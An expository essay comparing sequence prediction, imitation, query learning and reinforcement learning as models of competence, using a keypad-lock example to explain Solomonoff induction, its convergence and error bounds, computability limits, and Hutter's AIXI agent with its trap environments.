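# Passive Prediction, Imitation, Query Learning and Reinforcement Learning as Models of Competence

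## Four ways to set a learner a task

Learning theory is the part of computer science and statistics that studies how well a learner, usually an algorithm, can do with the data it gets. A typical result gives an upper limit on the number of errors a certain kind of learner will make, or a lower limit on the number of observations any learner needs to succeed. Every such result assumes a protocol, which is a fixed order in which the learner receives inputs, produces outputs and gets feedback. The result may not hold under a different protocol, even if what has to be learned is the same.

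Four protocols cover a large part of the field. In sequence prediction, the learner forecasts the next item in a series. In imitation, it watches a demonstrator and then has to behave in the same way. In query learning, it puts questions to a source of truthful answers, and in reinforcement learning, it acts and collects rewards. The protocols differ most in whether the learner's output affects its next input. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), a survey of idealised theories of prediction and action, illustrates this difference with everyday decisions. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, so the survey calls that setting passive. A patient may die of the wrong treatment, and a chess player may lose the game through one mistake. The survey calls such settings active and rates their analysis "immensely more involved". How far that is true depends on the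 protocol and on what "involved" means.

A keypad lock is a small test case for all four tasks. It has two keys, 0 and 1, and opens to one ten-digit code, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible codes. The code never changes, and nobody tells the learner what it is.

### Sequence prediction

Whatever produces the learner's inputs is the environment, and the record so far of outputs and inputs is the history. The prediction loop runs as follows:

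1. The learner looks at the symbols so far.
2. It gives a probability to each symbol that could come next.
3. The environment reveals the true next symbol.
4. That symbol joins the history, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a display beside the lock shows the code one digit at a time, over and over, and the learner forecasts each digit. This environment is passive, meaning that its behaviour does not depend on the learner's outputs. As the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it". The feedback is unusually rich because the true digit appears whatever the forecast was, so the learner can work out how every other forecast would have fared.

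Prediction covers more tasks than its name suggests. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) recasts classification as prediction by writing each item, followed by its class, in one long sequence. The learner then classifies a new item by predicting the next entry.

A predictor can use Bayesian inference to turn a history into probabilities. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment, each of which gives a probability to every possible sequence. Each hypothesis has a prior, a weight that expresses how strongly the learner believes it before seeing any data. For the lock, the list could have one hypothesis per code, each with a prior of 1/1,024, though a learner who suspects that the owner chose an easy code could give 0000000000 a higher prior. When data come in, the learner multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis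 gave to those data, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. These new weights are the posteriors. If the priors are equal and the display starts with a 1, the posteriors of the 512 codes that start with 0 fall to zero and those of the other 512 rise to 1/512 each.

The learner does not have to pick a winner from the list. It can forecast with the mixture, which is the average of all the hypotheses weighted by belief:

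P(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Here ν runs over the hypotheses, w(ν) is the prior of ν, and ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the sequence x. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a learner can predict well in this way without identifying the true environment μ, though they require μ to be among the hypotheses.

One common way to score the forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit if the predictor gave probability 1/2 to the digit that appears, two bits if it gave 1/4, zero if it gave 1, and infinite if it gave 0. If the source is a fair coin, nobody can do better than one bit per toss on average, and it would be odd to call that a failure. Success therefore means coming close to the forecasts of someone who knows μ.

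Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory in 1964, put every computable source on the list of hypotheses. A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer, written as a string of bits, and a sequence or a rule for probabilities is computable if some program works it out. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this list includes essentially any environment that science deals with, since scientific models consist of precise rules. Solomonoff gave simpler sources more weight and proved that the resulting mixture soon forecasts almost as well as μ itself, for any computable μ.

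"Simpler" here means having lower Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity because a short program can repeat the digit, while a thousand random digits generally need a program about as long as one that writes them all out. Similarly, the complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. A simple environment can produce complex strings. A fair coin has a very small K(μ), since "one half each time" describes it completely, but almost every long record of its tosses is very complex. K also depends on the choice of computer, but for any two general-purpose machines the difference stays below a fixed constant, whatever the string.

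A learner can use forecasts to make decisions and still remain within this protocol. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a patient whose test result implies a 10% chance of cancer, with a loss of 1 for overlooking a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient. Predicting "no cancer" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 (misprinted as 0.01 in the treatise), while predicting cancer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the less probable prediction is better. Hutter treats such decisions as intermediate between prediction and action. As long as its choices do not affect μ and the losses are known in advance, the learner can minimize its expected loss over the whole run by choosing the option with the least expected loss at every step.

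### Imitation

1. The learner receives recordings of a demonstrator: a series of situations, each with the action that the demonstrator took.
2. From these it forms a policy, which is a rule that gives the next action for every history.
3. The learner takes over. The policy gives an action, the environment returns the next situation, and so on, without the demonstrator.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, treats learning a policy as a prediction problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in physical systems, explains that the learner picks the policy with the lowest log loss on the recorded actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes as an advantage that the method needs no rewards and no knowledge of how the environment works.

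In imitation, the learner is thus passive during training, when the demonstrator chooses the data, and active after the hand-over, when its own actions help to decide which situations it meets. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, points out that a policy may therefore err little in the demonstrator's situations and still err a great deal in those it reaches by itself. Some versions of the protocol reduce this difficulty. In interactive imitation, for example, the demonstrator also supplies the right action for situations that the learner has reached, which brings imitation close to asking questions.

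In the lock example, a camera has filmed the owner coming home on twenty evenings. The learner studies the film and then tries the keypad. The film shows the right keys in the right order, but if the owner never pressed a wrong key, it doesn't show what the owner does after a mistake.

*Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation methods, describes the learner's goal as "a behaviour akin to that of the expert". Taken strictly, that includes the expert's faults, so if the owner always rattles the door before entering the code, a perfect imitator rattles it too.

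### Query learning

The protocol comes from Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*. Until then, theorists had usually assumed that somebody or something hands the learner a sequence of examples. Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, let the learner ask. There is a target, an unknown set of items, and the loop is short:

1. The learner chooses a question about the target.
2. It receives a truthful answer.
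3. It asks again, or it stops and names the target.

Two of the question types she studied matter most. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular item belongs to the target. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and is told either that it is correct or that it is wrong, along with a counterexample, which is an item on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. She illustrates both with poker, where the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner might present a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the answer would be no. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose "all pairs in which the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". This is wrong, and the same two hands could be the counterexample. The learner cannot choose which counterexample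 it receives, and a method counts as successful only if it works for every possible choice.

For exact identification, Angluin allows the learner "one guess, and that guess must be exactly right". A predictor may still make occasional errors, provided they eventually stop.

The learner's questions don't change the target, but the answers depend on them, so the learner's output shapes its later inputs. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, see the same pattern when a company releases a language model and revises it after users flag bad responses, because the users' complaints concern what that particular model produced. They also study less informative feedback, in which the learner is told that its hypothesis is wrong on some item but not what the right answer is. The missing answer makes a difference when there are many possible labels,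 but not when there are only two.

The lock's target is a set with a single member, the code. "Does 0110100111 open it?" is a membership query.

### Reinforcement learning

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the loop in terms of an agent, which is simply a learner that acts:

1. The agent's policy takes the history and gives an action.
2. The environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number.
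3. Both join the history, and the next cycle starts.

The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward over its lifetime. Rewards can be sparse. In chess, the environment might return 0 after each move until the game ends, then +1 or −1, so the agent has to work out which of its moves led to the result.

In probability notation, an agent's task differs from a predictor's by one added condition. A predictor faces a source μ(next input | past inputs), and an agent faces μ(next input | past inputs and all actions so far). Because its inputs depend on its actions, the agent sees only the consequences of what it did. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who observes how a patient responds to the treatment given, but never how the same patient would have responded to another. An action can also change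 the environment so that something that was possible before no longer is.

At the lock, an action is the entry of a complete ten-digit code. The agent observes whether the door opens, and its reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A single entry gives the agent exactly as much information as a membership query. Foster and Rakhlin treat separately the kind of learning in which the learner chooses its data "but earns no reward along the way", where a question uses up only the query itself. For the agent, every failed entry is also a cycle without reward. Unlike a truthful teacher, a keypad may also be built to jam after three wrong codes.

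### The protocols side by side

| | Sequence prediction | Imitation | Query learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the data** | The environment | The demonstrator, until the hand-over | The learner chooses the questions; the source chooses any counterexamples | The agent and the environment together |
| **Does the output change later inputs?** | No | Not in training; yes afterwards | Yes, though the target stays fixed | Yes, and it may change the environment too |
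| **Feedback** | The true next symbol, whatever the forecast | The demonstrator's action in each recorded situation; no reward | A truthful answer, sometimes with a counterexample | An observation and a reward, for the action taken only |
| **Success** | Forecasts close to those of someone who knows μ | Behaviour like the demonstrator's | The exact target | The highest expected total reward |
| **At the lock** | Forecast the digits on a display | Watch the owner, then open the door | Ask whether a given code is the right one | Enter codes until the door opens |

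### Three meanings of "more demanding"

Calling one of these protocols more demanding than another may mean that *more errors are unavoidable*, in that even the best possible learner will, in the worst case, make more wrong forecasts, ask more questions or waste more actions before it succeeds. Foster and Rakhlin call the number of interactions that a problem requires its statistical complexity, and most theorems on these protocols concern quantities of this kind. The counts should be compared with care, because a wrong forecast at the display concerns one digit, while a wrong entry at the keypad concerns all ten.

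It may also mean that *more must be known*. To predict the display, a learner needs to know only which digit comes next. The doctor needs to know what each treatment would do, and no number of records of patients who all received the same treatment will show that. Assumptions also count as things that must be known. Decision theory specifies how an agent should best act when μ is known, and Hutter remarks that "things dramatically change" when it is not. AIXI, his idealised agent, is an attempt at that harder case.

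It may also mean that *more must be computed*. Chess is demanding only in this sense, since the rules leave nothing to find out and a machine with unlimited computing power would play perfectly. Reducing errors can even increase the computing required. Solomonoff's mixture makes few errors, but no computer can calculate it exactly. Angluin describes a milder case, a strategy for equivalence queries that always proposes the set of elements that most of the remaining hypotheses include. Every counterexample removes at least half of those hypotheses, so N hypotheses take about log₂ N questions at most, provided that the learner may propose sets that are not themselves on the list. The direct way to run this strategy is to list all the remaining hypotheses, which she calls infeasible for most domains. Any computer can hold the 1,024 entries needed for a ten-digit binary code, but a hundred-digit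 code would need about 10^30.

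## Solomonoff's standard: predicting a sequence one cannot influence

At the passive lock, where a display repeats the ten-digit code, the learner can predict each digit by majority vote. It starts with a list of all 1,024 possible codes, predicts the digit that most of the remaining codes have in the current place, and removes the codes that the display contradicts. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining codes, as in Angluin's strategy for equivalence queries, so the learner makes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes however long the display runs.

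For this lock, the vote is tied on every digit until the code has appeared once in full, so each digit halves the list of remaining codes whether or not the learner guessed it correctly. After ten digits only one code remains, and the learner makes no further mistakes. If the owner chose the code at random, the learner makes five mistakes on average over those ten digits.

The votes can also be weighted by each code's prior. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes if the true code has prior w. Suppose the learner suspects a lazy owner, gives 0000000000 a prior of 1/4 and shares the rest equally among the other 1,023 codes. The limit for the lazy code falls to two mistakes. Every other code now has a prior of about 1/1,364, and since log₂ 1,364 is about 10.4, the limit for those codes is still ten. Favoring a suspected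 code can therefore lower the limit a good deal if the suspicion is right and barely raise it otherwise, provided that no code gets a prior of zero.

Solomonoff extended the same idea from 1,024 codes to every computable source, including random ones. For a random source, success means predicting nearly as well as someone who knows the source.

### The universal distribution

Solomonoff's mixture, the universal distribution M, has a definition that does without any list. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin over and over and feeds the results into such a machine as if they were a program. Most of these strings of bits make the machine print nothing of interest, but some produce patterns. M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x. Since a particular program p comes up with probability 2^(−length of p),

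M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where p runs over the programs whose output starts with x, without superfluous bits at the end. A program that is ten bits longer than another counts 1/1,024 as much, so short programs supply most of the probability. A million 1s in a row have a short program, for example, and M gives that string a vastly higher probability than the 2^(−1,000,000) it would have if the digits came from a fair coin.

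Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a Bayesian mixture over sources, with the prior 2^(−K(ν)) for each source ν, gives the same distribution up to a constant factor. The mixture also has to include some sources whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. A mixture that includes random sources can match one made of deterministic programs because uncertainty about which program is running has the same effect as chance. In their example, a person who is 60% sure that a cat is behind the first of two doors assigns that a probability of 0.6, even though the cat's location isn't random.

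Everything else rests on a property called dominance. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

for every string x and every computable source μ, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine but not on x. If K(μ) is 10 bits, M gives every string at least about a thousandth of the probability that μ gives it. The equal mixture of 1,024 codes stands in the same relation to each code.

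Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is smaller than M(x). The difference is in effect the probability that the sequence ends at x. The normalised version of M divides this difference proportionally between the two possible next symbols, so that their probabilities sum to one. The convergence theorem and the error bound that follow hold for both versions.

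### Why the forecasts converge

Solomonoff's convergence theorem concerns a binary sequence from a computable source μ. At each step, M and μ each give a probability that the next symbol is a 1. The theorem limits the sum of the squared differences between the two, which I will write out as a formula only in its last line. Up to constants that depend on the machine, the proof runs as follows:

1. By dominance, μ(x) / M(x) ≤ 2^K(μ) for every string x.
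2. Taking natural logarithms gives ln(μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2. Because this holds for every string of n symbols, it also holds for the average over the strings that μ produces. The average is the relative entropy Dₙ, the expected excess of M's log loss over μ's in n steps, so Dₙ ≤ K(μ) ln 2.
3. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Dₙ therefore splits into one expected excess for each step.
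4. If μ gives the next 1 a probability of p and M gives it q, then 2(p − q)² is at most the expected excess at that step. This is Pinsker's inequality. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the left side is 0.0200 and the right side 0.0204.
5. Adding up the steps gives: expected Σ (p − q)² ≤ ½ Dₙ ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2. Since n does not appear on the right, the limit also holds for an infinite sequence.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* follows the same steps for any finite alphabet and any Bayesian mixture, replacing K(μ) ln 2 with ln(1/w), where w is the prior of the true source. His version lacks the factor ½ because he sums the squared errors over all possible next symbols.

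For a source with K(μ) = 1,000 bits, a program about as long as 125 typed characters, the limit is ½ × 1,000 × 0.693, or about 347. Each step at which the forecast differs from the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum. The expected number of such steps over the whole infinite sequence is therefore below 35,000, and the chance that there are more than 3.5 million is below 1%. The same argument holds for any other margin, so the difference tends to zero with probability one. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the forecasts also converge for events in the indefinite future, such as "there will never be another 0".

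The theorem doesn't determine when the bad steps occur. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that after n 1s in a row, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to the next bit being 0. That probability is higher after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because a round number has a shorter description. The peaks are tiny and their sum is finite. But *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* confirms that the universality of M rules out useful statements about any particular step, so competence in Solomonoff's sense is a property of the whole run.

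The limit also depends on the choice of machine, since K(μ) does. If the values of K(μ) on two machines differ by at most 1,000 bits, switching machines raises the limit by at most 347. That hardly matters over an infinite sequence, but it may matter more than anything else over the first few hundred symbols. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical chapter that draws on his 2018 doctoral thesis, notes that anyone who can pick two machines after seeing a sequence can make the ratio between their probabilities for it as large as they like. The theorem still holds for every universal machine, but it gives no reason to trust one version of M over another when data are scarce.

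The assumption that μ is computable is less of a weakness than it seems, because Sterkenburg derives a guarantee that requires no assumption about where the sequence comes from. Applying dominance to a single string and taking base-2 logarithms shows that a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor on its list by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that predictor's prior. A computable predictor with a complexity of 100 bits can therefore beat M by at most about 100 bits on any sequence, however long. Hutter covers the case where the true source is not on the list but a similar one is. If the total relative entropy between the two never exceeds c, the bound on Dₙ rises by at most c.

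### From forecasts to errors and decisions

Most people would count wrong guesses rather than squared differences. Suppose a predictor always guesses the symbol to which M gives the higher probability, and let E be the expected number of errors that some comparison predictor makes on the same stretch of the sequence. The natural comparison is with someone who knows μ. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives this limit:

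extra errors ≤ H + √(4EH + H²), with H = K(μ) ln 2

again up to a constant in H. For K(μ) = 100 bits, H is about 69.3. If the informed predictor makes E = 1,000,000 errors, the term under the root is about 277 million, its root is about 16,650, and the total comes to about 16,700 extra errors, or 1.7%. With a hundred times as many unavoidable errors, the excess falls to 0.17%. If the informed predictor makes no errors at all, the formula allows 2H, or about 139. The voting argument does better here: each wrong guess at least halves M's probability for the sequence so far, which dominance keeps above 2^(−100), so about 100 mistakes are possible at most.

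A limit on a predictor's errors does not guarantee that its probabilities converge to the true ones, because forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same guess. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore presents the error bound and the convergence result as complementary. Hutter shows that the error bound is tight for some lists and priors, so no one could improve it in general. He also shows that no other predictor does at least as well as the mixture in every environment and better in at least one.

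Good probabilities also lead to good decisions, as long as the decisions don't affect the sequence. Suppose that carrying an umbrella means a loss of 0.1 whatever the weather, and getting wet means a loss of 1. Someone who knows that the probability of rain is p should take the umbrella if p is above 0.1. Someone who relies on a forecast q decides differently only if 0.1 lies between p and q. The mistake then raises the expected loss by the difference between p and 0.1, which is no more than the difference between p and q, so a small error in the forecast does little harm. For example, if p is 0.15 and q is 0.08, leaving the umbrella at home gives an expected loss of 0.15 instead of 0.10.

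Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves a general version for any losses between 0 and 1:

√(loss with M) ≤ √(loss with μ) + √(2 K(μ) ln 2)

Both losses are expected totals over the same stretch of the sequence. If K(μ) is 100 bits and the lowest possible total is 1,000,000, a decision-maker who relies on M loses at most about 1,023,700, or 2.4% more. The same reasoning applies to a gambler whose bets don't affect the dice. Hutter concludes that if any betting scheme is profitable on average, the one based on the mixture eventually becomes profitable too.

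The proof relies on the weather being the same whatever any forecaster decides. The forecaster learns from the record that μ would have produced anyway, so a bad decision incurs its loss once and does not affect the data that come later. When a learner's choices change its later inputs, a bad decision can also lead to further losses.

The strongest case for passive prediction as a measure of competence is that one predictor, with no teacher and no knowledge of the subject, predicts every computable source almost as well as an expert on that source. This holds whether the predictor is scored on its guesses, its stated probabilities or any bounded loss. Few other definitions of competence come with so broad a guarantee.

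### When only part of the sequence has a pattern

The convergence theorem assumes that a computable source produced the whole sequence. In practice, only part of it may follow a rule. When a learner classifies photographs, the labels may depend on the pictures in a simple way even though nobody could specify a source for the pictures. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, reduce the problem to a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits are arbitrary. At the lock, the display might alternate between a digit of the code and a digit that a passer-by makes up. A child would soon see the pattern, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee that M will learn it.

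If a computable rule sometimes abstains but forecasts the next bit infinitely often, and is right every time it forecasts, then the probability that normalised M gives to the true bit in those places tends to one. The proof considers the programs that print the record correctly up to such a place and then print the wrong bit. Since one can use the rule to detect where such a program goes wrong, one can convert it into a program that stops there. Programs that print a given record and then stop make up a vanishing share of all programs that print it, including those that continue, so the probability that normalised M gives to the wrong bit tends to zero.

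Unnormalised M can fail on the same task. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of doubled bits on which M's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to one, because M assigns too much probability to the sequence being about to end. Normalising does not change the ratio between the probabilities of the two bits, so someone who only guesses the likelier bit will eventually be right with either version. But the unnormalised probabilities stay wrong, and a decision that depends on them could be wrong too.

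The positive result is still weaker than the convergence theorem, because it guarantees eventual success but doesn't limit the number of errors made before then. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the complexity of the rule limits the total number of errors, and whether the result extends to rules that involve chance.

### What the learner need not know

Solomonoff's standard does not require a predictor to identify the true source, which can be impossible for a very long time. Suppose one hypothesis is that the display will repeat the code for ever, and another is that it will do so for a billion digits and then show only zeros. The first billion digits cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, but both give the same forecasts for those digits. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the focus on forecasts on practical grounds, arguing that only forecasts of what is still to come can improve a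 decision.

The learner also need not be right about sequences that did not occur. The convergence theorem weights each history by the probability that μ gives it, so impossible histories have no weight. If the code starts with a 1, M's forecast after a 0 doesn't matter. This omission is reasonable for a passive learner, since nothing it does could have led to that history, but it would be a serious gap for a learner that could have caused the 0 by acting differently.

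### What no computer can do

Hutter wrote that, computation aside, the problem of sequence prediction "could be viewed as essentially solved", but computation is a large exception. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but we can never know how close the estimate is, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x. A forecast is the ratio of two such values, so estimates of it can move up or down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approach M's forecasts steadily from below.

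A better definition would not help, because for any computable predictor one can write a program that runs a copy of it on the record so far and prints the opposite of its forecast. The predictor is then wrong at every step. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. The environment is still passive, because the program uses only its own copy and would print the same digits whatever the learner predicted. The argument fails for M only because no program can compute M's forecasts.

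Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, because the program that contradicts a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Such predictors exist, and the simplest need only slightly more than n bits.

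A thousand-bit program is small, so finding the right one is a bigger obstacle than its size. Legg proves that, for any consistent formal system of mathematics, once a complexity level is high enough, the system contains no proof that any particular predictor can learn to predict every sequence up to that level. If there were such a proof, a short program could search through all proofs, find it and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which is impossible for one this powerful. Legg estimates that this limit starts on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine.

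Two of Legg's other results make this limitation less severe. First, simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that looks for repetition, for example, can learn a repeating code of any length. Second, a single, fairly simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. That bound allows about 10^90 steps for the 300th symbol, so nobody could in practice generate the sequences that demand a complex predictor. But the simple predictor also takes an enormous number of steps, and Legg notes that the argument for the limitation still works when complexity includes computing time, so a fast predictor will fail on some sequence that is nearly as fast to compute.

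Sterkenburg doubts that universality achieves much under these conditions. Ideally, a universal predictor would learn every computable pattern and be computable itself, but Putnam's argument shows that it cannot do both. Defenders reply that M is an ideal to approximate, or in Solomonoff's words a "gold standard". But a computer must stop approximating at some point, and if it follows a rule for when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor that fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation of M for a suitable choice of machine, so the advice to approximate M gives no reason to prefer one method over another.

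He is also sceptical that M justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The proof of convergence uses only dominance, which holds for any prior that gives every computable source some weight. The same distributions also arise if one replaces the fair coin with other sources of noise, and the link between short programs and high probability is then less clear. Simplicity affects the bounds, since K(μ) appears in each of them, but convergence does not depend on it.

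These objections are strong against M as a method and fairly strong against it as a guide to building one. They are much weaker against the standard by which Solomonoff judged M, which is how far a predictor's forecasts fall short of those of someone who knows the source. This standard applies to any predictor, and an ordinary computer can meet it in full for a finite list of computable sources, with ln(1/w) in place of K(μ) ln 2. Someone still has to choose the list, which is easy in the lock example because there are only 1,024 codes.

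## Hutter's standard: acting in an unknown environment

Solomonoff's bounds hold because the learner's forecasts do not affect the sequence. In 2000, Hutter used this condition to divide the problems of artificial intelligence. He argued that when the outputs do not influence the environment, as in sequence prediction and classification, the problem is one of induction, and Solomonoff's mixture solves it if one ignores limits on computation. In games and optimisation the outputs do influence the environment, and Hutter held that these problems cannot be reduced to induction.

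Optimisation here means looking for the lowest value of an unknown function in few trials. Suppose a manufacturer wants the cheapest of many production processes but can test only some of them. Each process has a fixed cost, which testing does not change. Each test measures the cost of one process, which the manufacturer chooses. Hutter points out that a learner who tries to get the lowest value in every trial does badly. A process that will probably be expensive may still be the best one to test, because its cost would reveal something about the others.

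Once a chess player's policy is fixed, the game is a single source of moves, and a predictor can forecast the sequence it produces. But the player's task is to choose the policy. Different policies lead to different sequences, so the player has to compare the sources that would result from each way of playing.

### A mixture with actions in it

Hutter's plan was to keep Solomonoff's mixture and build actions into it. Write a for an action and x for the input that follows it, which consists of an observation and a reward r. An environment is then a rule that gives the probability of the inputs x₁…xₙ for every list of actions a₁…aₙ, where no input may depend on later actions. The simplest kind is a program q that reads the actions one at a time and prints an input after each. The universal environment mixture ξ adds up such programs:

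ξ(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ 2^(−length of q)

Here q runs over the programs that produce the inputs x₁…xₙ when given the actions a₁…aₙ. This is Solomonoff's definition of M with the actions added as conditions. The mixture assigns probabilities only to the inputs, not to the agent's actions. As with M, summing over environments ν that involve chance, with weights 2^(−K(ν)), gives the same result up to a constant factor.

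For the keypad, the mixture ξ includes a program that opens the door when the agent enters 0110100111 and another that does the same but jams after three failures. The jamming program has less weight because it is slightly longer. The agent may not know what earns a reward either, but as Hutter notes, this needs no separate treatment. Rewards are part of the input, so the mixture already covers the different ways an environment might assign them.

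### How AIXI chooses

AIXI is the agent that maximizes its expected total reward according to ξ. In cycle k of a life of m cycles, it takes the action aₖ that achieves the maximum in

max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where max(a) means the highest value over all possible actions and Σ(x) the sum over all possible inputs. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

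1. The factor ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) is the weight of one complete life: the history as it really happened, followed by one possible future.
2. The bracket contains the rewards that the agent would still collect in that future.
3. Σ(xₘ) adds up the weighted rewards over everything that the last action might bring. Apart from a factor that is the same for every choice, this is an average.
4. max(aₘ) picks the best last action for the history that the agent will have seen by then.
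5. Each pair further to the left does the same for an earlier cycle, until the calculation arrives at the present.

The agent carries out aₖ, observes the real input and then calculates everything again.

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent can react to what it sees. Suppose a lock's code is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the agent has two cycles and gets a reward of 1 each time the lock opens. An agent that had to choose both entries in advance could expect a total of 1, whichever entries it chose. An agent that can react enters 0, then repeats it if the lock opens and switches to 1 if it doesn't. Its total is 2 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 1.5.

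The formula also determines when AIXI explores, without a separate rule. Suppose that opening the ten-digit lock gives a reward of 1 each time, and pressing a button beside it gives 0.01. If all 1,024 codes are equally likely, a single entry has an expected reward of about 0.001, so an agent that looks only one cycle ahead always presses the button. With 100 cycles left, trying the codes in turn has an expected total reward of about 4.9, because a code found early can be reused in every later cycle, while pressing the button gives a total of 1.0. With ten cycles left, the totals are about 0.05 and 0.10, so the button is better. A predictor never has to choose between exploring and collecting a known reward, because it sees the true symbol whatever it guesses.

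The length of the agent's life therefore matters. Hutter imagines a worker who can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, and who gets a reward only on holidays. In a life of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. A longer life justifies a longer stretch of work, so a worker with no last day keeps working forever and never gets a reward. This happens even though the worker knows μ, the rules of the environment, perfectly.

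Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation, which a passive forecaster can avoid. With two possible actions and two possible inputs per cycle, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, possible futures over twenty cycles.

### What carries over from prediction

Dominance survives the addition of actions:

ξ(x | a) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x | a)

for every string of inputs x and every string of actions a, up to a constant factor. The rest of Solomonoff's convergence proof then goes through line by line. Both ξ and μ take the same actions as given, so no step has to compare one action with another. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators". The expected sum of the squared differences between ξ's and μ's probabilities for the inputs that actually occur therefore has the same limit as in passive prediction, however the agent behaves.

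The forecasts also converge when made several cycles ahead. Hutter's original version set a fixed limit on the number of cycles. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* reports that convergence holds without this limit, though it can be slow.

AIXI looks promising because an agent that knows μ and maximizes its expected reward does as well as any agent can, and ξ's forecasts come to agree with μ's. Hutter therefore expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program would learn significantly faster, measured in interaction cycles. He did not prove this claim, and he also worked out examples that limit what anyone could prove.

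### Heaven and hell

An agent could face either of two environments, each with the actions 0 and 1, where only the first action affects the rewards. In one, an agent that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 in every cycle, and an agent that starts with 1 never gets any reward. In the other, these outcomes are reversed. Hutter calls the outcomes heaven and hell.

An agent that knows its environment collects m rewards in m cycles, but for an agent that does not, any first action leads to hell in one of the two environments. Tossing a fair coin earns m/2 on average in both, and biasing the coin to do better in one environment means doing worse in the other. Every policy therefore falls short by at least m/2 on average in at least one environment, and this shortfall grows with the length of the agent's life.

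A passive predictor with two hypotheses makes at most one mistake if it votes by weight. Complexity does not explain the difference, because both environments have very short programs. K(μ) stays small and fixed while m can be arbitrarily large, so no bound on the loss can depend on K(μ) alone. The convergence theorem still holds, and an agent in hell soon correctly predicts a reward of zero in every cycle.

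A lock that jams after one wrong code is the same trap with worse odds. Suppose each opening earns a reward of 1 and the agent enters one code a day for 1,000 days. The owner, who knows the code, collects 1,000. For a stranger with no information, any first code opens one of the 1,024 possible locks and jams the other 1,023, so picking at random gives an expected total of 0.98. Entering no code would be no better, since a closed door earns nothing. If the lock jammed only after the third wrong code, the stranger's chance of getting in would rise from about 0.1% to 0.3%.

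In 2003, Hutter concluded that bounds like those for prediction "can hold for no active agent". This is correct for an agent that must be ready for every computable environment, but too strong for some narrower classes of environment. If the environment consists of independent episodes, like a series of chess games, losing one game doesn't hurt the agent's chances in the next, and Hutter thought useful bounds would probably be easier to prove for such environments.

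### One correct code among 1,024

An agent can miss out on reward even in an environment without a trap. Hutter considers an agent with N possible outputs, one of which always earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. An ordinary lock that never jams is an example.

To find the worst case for a given policy, suppose that every try fails. The agent gets the same answer each time, so its policy determines the whole series of tries in advance. The first N − 1 tries include at most N − 1 different outputs, so the agent has left at least one untried. In the environment where that output is correct, the policy fails N − 1 times in a row.

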